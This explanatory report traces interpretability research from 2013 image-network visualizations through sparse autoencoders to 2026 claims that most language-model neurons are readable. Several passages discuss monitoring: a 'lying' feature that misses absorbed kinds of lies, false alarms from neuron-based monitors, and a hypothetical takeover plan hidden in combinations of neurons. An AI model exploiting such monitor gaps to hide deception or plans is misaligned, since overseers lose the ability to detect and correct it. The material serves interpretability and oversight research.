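These estimates of what is possible in time assume a certain pace of research, which AI agents may be changing. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues already used agents for some of their investigations. Goodfire now sells access to Silico, an agent that runs interpretability experiments, for $1,000 a month. According to Cognitive Revolution, that buys five to ten experiments a week, and Goodfire hopes to double that number within a couple of months. Balsam thinks the work suits agents unusually well because it consists of testing guesses about a system too complicated for anyone to think about all at once.

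AI agents could remove some of the obstacles posed by human limits. Greenblatt's 200,000-page explanation would take one person years to read, but a large team of agents could read it and answer questions about it. Cammarata's forecast depends on such help. He expects a simple method, applied on an enormous scale, to succeed "as automated scientists keep improving".

It is less clear whether agents will help interpretability win Amodei's race, because they also speed up the rest of AI research. Suppose that, at the present pace, interpretability needs six more years and dangerous AI needs three. If agents double the speed of both, interpretability needs three years and dangerous AI needs a year and a half, so interpretability still loses. To finish first, it would have to speed up more than twice as much as the rest of AI research. That could happen, since many interpretability experiments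 don't require training a new model. But the same tools are also useful for making models more capable. In a one-day event at Goodfire, staff used Silico to remove half the parameters from models without losing performance, and an outside user rescued a training run that had collapsed.

Karnofsky was already worried in 2013 about trusting one AI system's explanation of another. Silico runs only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so people don't fully understand the models doing the explaining either. DeepMind's way of measuring progress helps somewhat, because when an agent reports that a model has a certain hidden goal, researchers who planted the goal themselves can tell whether the agent is right. They can also test a claim about a neuron by changing the neuron and seeing what the model does. But they have no such check when an agent says it found nothing else.

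Balsam, who sells the agents, would still like more time. He told Cognitive Revolution that ideally developers would build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause "for a little while".

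## Do the parts of a network have readable meanings? Evidence to 2025

Readable parts are the lowest of the four levels of transparency. When Yudkowsky and Amodei argued in October 2013, researchers could read very few parts of a network. They could make sense of the first layer of an image network, whose parameters line up with pixels, but not much beyond it.

### Pictures of what neurons respond to

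The following month Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, published a way to examine deeper layers. They showed a photograph to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, chose one activation in a middle layer, and set the others in that layer to zero. Then they ran the network's operations in reverse until they got back to pixels. One operation keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, so it cannot be reversed exactly, but they had recorded where each of those activations came from and put it back there. The result was a faint image of part of the photograph, containing only what had caused the activation.

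The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The method also corrected bad guesses about what parts of the network responded to. One part of the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common. The reversed images showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

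Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs to see when the network changed its answer. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest activation in the fifth layer came from some text on the car, but covering a wheel affected the answer more than covering the text did. So a researcher can know what a part responds to without knowing how much the network relies on it. Zeiler and Fergus also found faults in the first two layers of the leading network of the day and changed its filters, which made it more accurate. This was similar to the debugging that Steinhardt had described to Yudkowsky.

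In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues at Google instead generated pictures from random noise. They calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron, changed the pixels to increase its activation, and repeated this many times. The resulting picture should contain only what drives the activation, without the many unrelated things in a photograph that activates the same neuron.

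Without further constraints, though, the method produces unrecognisable noise that strongly activates the neuron. The researchers got recognisable pictures by penalising fine-grained patterns, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture between steps to remove fragile patterns. Constraints learned from real images give the most realistic results, but nobody can be sure whether a detail came from the network or from the constraint.

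A clear picture can also suggest too narrow a meaning. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several different pictures for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog.

Another neuron, number 55 in a layer called mixed4e, responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* suggested that, given such cases, neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. Some earlier researchers had found random combinations of neurons just as meaningful as single neurons, while others had found single neurons meaningful more often. Olah and his colleagues mostly agreed with the second group, but they admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

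### "Zoom In" and the neuron for cats and cars

By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, where his team had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims that they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case), and people can understand them.
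2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The list is modelled on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first two survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

The researchers' best evidence was for neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to activate these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually fell while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also traced how the network built its curve detectors from simpler ones in the layer before. Most convincingly, they replaced the trained weights with ones they set by hand, based on their understanding of the network, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.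 This required knowing more than that the neurons' activations correlated with curves.

They had less evidence for the third claim. They had seen curve detectors in four families of image network, which they called anecdotal evidence.

The main difficulty was neuron 55, which responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The team could find no subtle property they shared. (Cammarata reinterpreted this neuron in 2026.) Such "polysemantic" neurons make circuits much harder to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

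Olah and colleagues found a hint of why such neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars. The next layer had no car neuron and instead spread the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it let the network store more features in the same number of neurons. It would do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared in the same place.

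### Three features in two dimensions

Two neurons can store three distinguishable features. The pair of activations is a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction on that plane, drawn as an arrow of length 1. If the three arrows are evenly spaced, any two are 120 degrees apart.

The network stores the active features by adding up their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the inner product of that sum with the feature's arrow. An arrow's inner product with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is cos 120° = −0.5. The network then replaces negative results with zero, as the one-neuron network at the start did.

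| Active features | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers the right two, but each at half its strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

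So the arrangement is worthwhile only if features are seldom active together. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then when at least one is active there is about a 1 per cent chance that another is too. If each is active half the time, that chance is 57 per cent, and the network would do better to drop one feature and give each of the others its own neuron.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer neurons than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, a network with room for two kept the two most important and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions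 and then in shapes such as pentagons. When the researchers removed the step that sets negative values to zero, the networks never used superposition.

Large networks have far more room for this. A layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but it has an enormous number that are nearly so, which is good enough if a little interference does no harm. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy models to real networks. They had shown that superposition can happen and when it helps. The idea that language models are full of it was an inference, based partly on how many of their neurons seemed to be polysemantic. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model each responded to an average of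 3.6 identifiable patterns.

Polysemantic neurons can form without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model predicts the next word perfectly in that context and gives three words equal probability in the others. Its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two contexts, the model always gives two words equal probability, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to make models readable by training them without superposition, and this was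 one of their reasons for giving up that approach.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Interpreting a large language model's many neurons by hand is slow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work by using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and picked out the 20 that activated a given neuron most. They gave these to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation and some text, then predicted the neuron's activations on that text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted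 and true activations. A score of 1 would mean the explanation predicted their rises and falls perfectly, and 0 would mean it was no help in predicting them.

The researchers published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those were for neurons that were not very interesting. Scores were lower for later layers and much lower for larger models.

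They also started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the neurons in that layer. This fits the idea that meanings belong to directions rather than neurons, but the researchers had adjusted the directions to score well and had not done the same for the neurons.

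A neuron could score low because it has no readable meaning, because GPT-4 failed to find the meaning, or because the meaning takes more than a sentence to state. GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, and its scores improved when the researchers had it generate counterexamples and revise its explanations. So the result put only a lower limit on how many neurons were readable.

Explanations with high scores had problems too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a neuron was active on all and only the text that its explanation described, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept in the explanation. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

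### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a simple way to approach it.

Take a layer's activations on one token and write them as a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder first calculates how active each of its features is:

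fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction it uses to detect feature i, b is a constant list that it subtracts from every input, and cᵢ is a constant that works as a threshold. It then tries to rebuild x from those features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the feature's own direction, with length 1, and n is the size of the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers, over billions of examples, to reduce the loss:

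|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, with a weight, λ, that the researcher chooses. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more features than neurons could otherwise reconstruct x in infinitely many ways, and its features would not have to mean anything. The penalty makes the autoencoder reconstruct each input from a few features, which should be the true ones if the network uses many features but activates only a few at a time.

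Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. It produces numbered directions, and people or language models then label each one by looking at the text on which it is active.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate the strength of every feature. If a feature's true strength is a, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a value of a − λ/2. OpenAI later avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active features.

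### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They called it roughly the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature.

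Those were hand-picked cases, so the researchers also took a sample. One of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not form a guess about what a typical neuron meant. When Claude used explanations to pick out which words a feature or neuron made more likely, it was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

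To test whether the features came only from patterns in the text, the researchers shuffled the model's weights at random and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Most of the interpretable features in this dictionary responded to just one token each, so the richer features in the original dictionary came from what the model had learned.

To test how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This harmed the model's predictions 21 per cent as much as deleting the activations did. With the largest dictionary, the figure fell to 5.5 per cent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues reported that the method also worked on a somewhat larger model, so its success did not depend on the model having only one layer.

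Bricken and colleagues now thought that much of what remained was a hard engineering problem, the kind AI companies are good at solving. But a dictionary with 100 features for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would need about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, even though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Anthropic later used this feature to make Golden Gate Claude. Other features responded to bugs in code, flattery and deception.

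Even the largest dictionary had obvious gaps, however. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. About two thirds of the dictionary's features were never active.

OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's researchers replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This result can't be compared directly with the 5.5 per cent for the one-layer model, which measures something different. Predictions improve slowly as computing power grows, so a modest loss of accuracy can undo the benefit of most of the computing power used to train a model. The comparison by computing power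 is more relevant to explaining what makes GPT-4 better than its predecessors, since the improvement may lie largely in the part that the dictionary misses.

### What the dictionaries got wrong

A larger dictionary often splits an old feature into several instead of finding a new one. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as random-looking letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, one of which responded mainly to digits, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. One large dictionary had over 100 features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues thought this was fairly harmless, because coarse and detailed descriptions can both be right. But enumerative safety depends on a complete list of features, and if the splitting never stops, it is hard to say what that list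 would be.

A worse problem is absorption. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on every word beginning with "e" except "elephant". This happens because the training loss includes a penalty of λ times the total strength of the active features. Suppose the activations on "elephant" contain two components at right angles, each of strength 1, for "begins with e" and for "elephant". Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder tilts the "elephant" direction to cover both components, that feature alone, at strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.4λ, and the "begins with e" feature stays inactive.

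Nobody looking at the examples that activate the feature most strongly would notice the exception. Someone using a feature for lying to monitor a model could have the same problem. The feature might activate on every lie in the test set but fail to activate on a particular kind that the set didn't include, because a more specific feature had absorbed it.

The features found also depend on how researchers train the dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this instability among the method's known failures. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same Llama model and the same data, changing only the random starting values, and only about 30 per cent of the features turned up each time. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found in two separate models may therefore have been one of the easier ones to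 find. The choice of data also matters. Dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chatbot conversations had one. If the features were the network's own basic units, we would expect different dictionaries to find more of the same ones.

Dictionaries also fail to rebuild part of the activations. Researchers found that they could predict much of this error from the original activations with a simple formula, so it has structure that the dictionaries systematically miss and can't be ignored as random noise. Making a dictionary larger reduces the error but helps people understand the model only up to a point, since a dictionary with one feature for every example would explain nothing.

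Sharkey and colleagues also question whether a list of separate directions is the right way to explain a network. Some language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and a list of 12 features does not capture that arrangement. A dictionary also describes a computation's input and output activations, but not the computation itself.

### Simple probes do as well

These problems would matter little if the features were still good enough to use, and in early 2025 two groups of researchers tested this by comparing the features with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to distinguish examples that have some property from examples that don't, such as true statements from false ones. People have used probes on language models since about 2016, and training one takes very little computing power.

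Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers for 113 tasks, some using raw activations and others using a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the features to help most under difficult conditions, so they also tested the classifiers with scarce, unbalanced, or mislabeled training examples, and with test data unlike the training data. Classifiers using the features did better on some individual tasks, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement under any of these conditions.

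Google DeepMind's team published a similar result in March 2025 after trying to detect users with harmful intentions from a model's activations. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. The best single feature from an autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt. The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and its broader change in research direction followed in December.

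A defender of sparse autoencoders could fairly call these tests one-sided. A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for and had labelled examples of, whereas an autoencoder is supposed to reveal things nobody thought of. Sometimes it does. In one dataset on whether sentences are grammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that was more accurate than the official labels. So sparse autoencoders may be better for exploring than for detecting something already known. But a dictionary that lacks a good direction for harmful intent, when a simple probe shows that the information is there, cannot be a complete account of the model. This omission also weakens the hope that a dictionary will reveal dangers nobody has thought of.

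### What researchers believed in late 2025

By the end of 2025, hardly any researchers doubted that networks contain some readable parts. In 2013, they could read little more than edges in the first layer of an image network. Since then, they had found features for particular bridges, programming errors and flattery in a commercial language model, and had shown that changing some of these features changed what the model wrote. Probes and steering worked well enough to suggest that many concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations, though several studies had shown that some do not.

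They agreed much less about whether anyone could read the rest. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, wrote that the field still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and that it was unclear whether the superposition hypothesis was true or merely useful. Amodei saw the number of concepts not yet found as a reason for more effort, while Nanda's team at DeepMind stopped trying to find them all.

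Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile begun to use methods related to the sparse autoencoder to trace how features combine when a language model answers a particular prompt. Superposition hindered this work too, because it creates stray connections between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) called these connections a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, as opposed to explaining one answer at a time.

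Both the optimists and the pessimists assumed that most individual neurons in a language model were unreadable. The evidence was largely that people and models had tried to describe neurons and failed, and the largest attempt had relied on GPT-4.

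## The 2026 claim that most neurons are already readable

Cammarata, who had started that attempt, later decided that he and much of the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. He called this a working hypothesis. His argument starts with image networks because the original evidence for superposition came from them.

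### A second look at the cat and car neuron

Neuron 55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, was the field's standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate it. When he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common, he decided that the neuron detected a V shape.

That reading can be tested on other pictures. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it fires for V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. These cases are better evidence than the cats and cars, because an explanation invented to connect cats with cars would fit flames only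 by chance. They also show that the wording matters. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying "pointy objects", and a dobermann has a fairly pointed face, so someone using that description might have wrongly predicted that the neuron would fire for it.

In his review, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. When Cammarata can't make sense of a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without listing groups of nouns.

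Better descriptions did not help with the last layer of InceptionV1, where Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames the network's design. He retrained it with later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the layer had been hard to interpret because the network had too few neurons for its concepts, these changes should not have helped so much, since they added no neurons.

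He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smaller ones should have had more neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron should recover it from them, but Cammarata now says that none does. It was the only circuit of this kind that he and Olah had shown, and he doesn't know of anyone who has published another.

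This does not refute the toy models of superposition, because those depended on rare features. A network that classifies photographs may have few rare features compared with a language model, which has to represent thousands of obscure people and places. The results for InceptionV1 are therefore only weak evidence about language models.

### How one neuron comes to cover several things

Some neurons in language models do respond to odd mixtures of inputs. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that, as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair.

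If superposition had produced the pair, researchers would learn almost nothing from it, because the network could have packed its concepts in many other ways nearly as well. They would first have to untangle the network, for example with a sparse autoencoder. If the neuron generalised, the two things are paired because the network treats them as similar, and researchers can start from the neuron as it is.

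Chains of association can connect almost anything. If every concept had 50 natural neighbours, three steps could reach up to 125,000 others. Cammarata's best answer to this objection is that he has watched neurons grow during training. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", his explanation would be wrong, however natural the chain looked afterwards. He says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find when he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design.

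Other neurons seemed to mix unrelated functions only because the observer had misread them. In a leading language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in base64. thezvi quotes him as saying that the addresses contained "pr" words when he decoded them. Another neuron responded to the Titanic and seemed to have several other, unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

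Finally, he argues that knowing what some neurons do helps researchers understand the neurons connected to them, just as each answer in a crossword supplies letters for the others. Larger models should make this easier because their neurons have narrower meanings. He describes one kind that tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. "Deception" is probably made of several smaller mechanisms, and someone who looked for it alone would have to separate it from many unexplained neurons.

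The crossword effect speeds up the work only if most of the early labels are right. A wrong label can mislead later ones, just as a wrong crossword answer supplies wrong letters, and a network has no printed solution to check against. Cammarata also suggests that this kind of study might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls that suggestion "highly speculative".

### What the percentages count

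Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for much larger models.

The one-neuron network described at the start of the report can only output zero or a positive number. A neuron in a model like Qwen multiplies two numbers, both calculated from the input, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Different kinds of input can produce the two extremes, and a "pole" is evidently one of these extremes. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a later study of how to score features, OpenAI's older scoring method set negative activations to zero before passing them to GPT-4, so it would have ignored one pole of every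 neuron.

Counting by poles is reasonable, but it gives a more favourable result than counting by neurons. A neuron that responds to chess at one pole and cheese at the other has two unrelated meanings, yet it counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, only 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he looked closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He is wary of applying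 one standard to every neuron, and says he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

His figures for GPT-2 XL made a stronger impression on the press because OpenAI had studied the same model in 2023.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | A random sample of 500 |
| Source of the explanations | GPT-4 | Cammarata, working with newer AI tools |
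| Question | Does the explanation predict the neuron's activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
| Share that passed | 1.7 per cent | About 70 per cent |

A random sample of 500 neurons is large enough to keep the margin of error to about 4 percentage points either way. The problem is that the two percentages measure different things, and a neuron can pass either test while failing the other.

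Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 10 tokens about the Titanic, 3 on 200 tokens about other voyages, and 0 on another 790 tokens. An explanation that mentions only the Titanic picks out all the strongest activations. If GPT-4 uses it to predict 10 on those ten tokens and 0 everywhere else, the correlation with the true activations is about 0.61. That is a mediocre score, although most people would agree that this neuron has one main meaning. Conversely, the explanation "chess or cheese" could score 1 for a neuron that responds to exactly those two things.

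The cut-off also matters. The 1.7 per cent came from what Cammarata calls the project's "most generous measure". By the stricter standard of a score of at least 0.8, the share was about a fifth as large. Mowshowitz was right to warn that the 1.7 per cent and the new figures are not directly comparable. Some of the increase must come from better tools and some from an easier test. Scoring the new explanations of those 500 neurons by the old method would show how much comes from each.

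### Telling a shared meaning from an invented one

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. "Iy" and "do it yourself" could fairly count as two meanings with a shared history.

An observer can test a description of a neuron by writing it down and having someone who has seen only the description predict the neuron's activity on new inputs. Studying the same examples for longer won't settle the question, because a clever observer can find something in common between almost any two things. The most useful new inputs are those on which rival descriptions disagree. If neuron 55 detects V shapes, a V-shaped flame should activate it and a very round-faced cat should not. If it is just a neuron for cats and cars, the cat should activate it and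 the flame should not.

The observer needs testing too. A researcher could combine the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons, present them as coming from one, and see how often the observer finds a shared meaning. If the observer finds one in half of these fakes, then finding one in 90 per cent of real neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are readable. AI agents need this check at least as much as people do, because they can always suggest another interpretation.

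*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests based on prediction, using a newer Qwen model. It was published on 10 November as the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata was one of its five authors. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, and the researchers then checked what somebody could do with the description alone.

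First, another model judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Next, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced it with a simulation of its strong activations based on the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the damage that such a method could repair. Finally, they used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

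The last result would be very hard to get with an invented meaning. But it doesn't show that a description is complete, because a writer who knows only one of a neuron's triggers can still set a record. For example, the paper includes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would do well on all three tests.

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because telling text about Colorado from random text is much easier than telling it from text about Utah. Also, if a neuron fires strongly in only one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, about 98 per cent of the passages the judge flags will be false alarms. These errors matter little for understanding the neuron, but a lot for using its description to monitor a model.

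Tigges and colleagues also partly answered Nanda's complaint about definitions. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped together the activations in which the neuron played the same role. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. This method counts a neuron's meanings by how the network uses it rather than by whether the texts that activate it seem alike to a person, although researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the modes. Tigges and colleagues concluded that some neurons really are polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

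Their descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute to the model's performance. When the researchers deleted the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the model's main group of neurons, its loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They consider this a modest effect, but, as with GPT-4's dictionary, a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computing power. If doubling the computing power used to train a model lowers its loss by about 3 per cent, deleting the activations did roughly as much harm as halving that computing power.

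### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire has a commercial interest in networks being readable, so similar findings from others are helpful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. Shone did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. A person shown those two inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron fires had missed this completely.

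They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. They counted what a neuron contributes on particular occasions, while Cammarata counted everything that a pole responds to, so their result is not a second estimate of his 90 per cent. But it supports his view that many apparent mixtures come from looking in the wrong place.

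Some of the features that researchers trained separate networks to find may have been single neurons all along. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. Many of the features they learn closely match a single neuron. For a typical feature of this kind, if you pick one token on which the feature fires and one on which it doesn't, you can tell which is which from the neuron's activation at least 97.7 per cent of the time. That figure covers only the features that match a neuron. For those features, training a transcoder used a lot of computation to find what individual neurons already represented.

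Reading neurons directly takes fewer resources and lets researchers switch off exactly what they have described. But researchers had stopped doing it, partly because nobody stated a threshold for when a neuron counted as responding, and because readings from one study did not carry over to the next. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tries to fix this by requiring a reading to specify the inputs it covers, its unit, its resolution, and when people may use it. Cammarata is reluctant to standardise neurons like this, and he may be right that it would hide differences between them. Without a standard, though, another laboratory can't check whether the true figure for Qwen is 90 per cent or 60.

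Being readable also does not make neurons the best tool for every task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used readable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem a year and a half earlier.

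### What the labels could leave out

Nanda also worried that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nobody reading the two labels would notice the plan, even though both labels would be correct.

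Combinations of neurons probably carry much of what a model knows. Today's leading models have millions of neurons, far fewer than the billion concepts that Amodei guessed. If most neurons mainly represent one concept each, then either his guess was far too high or models express most concepts through several neurons at once. Models seem to express facts through several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented things related to the fact, which is encouraging because people may be able to understand a combination by reading the neurons in it.

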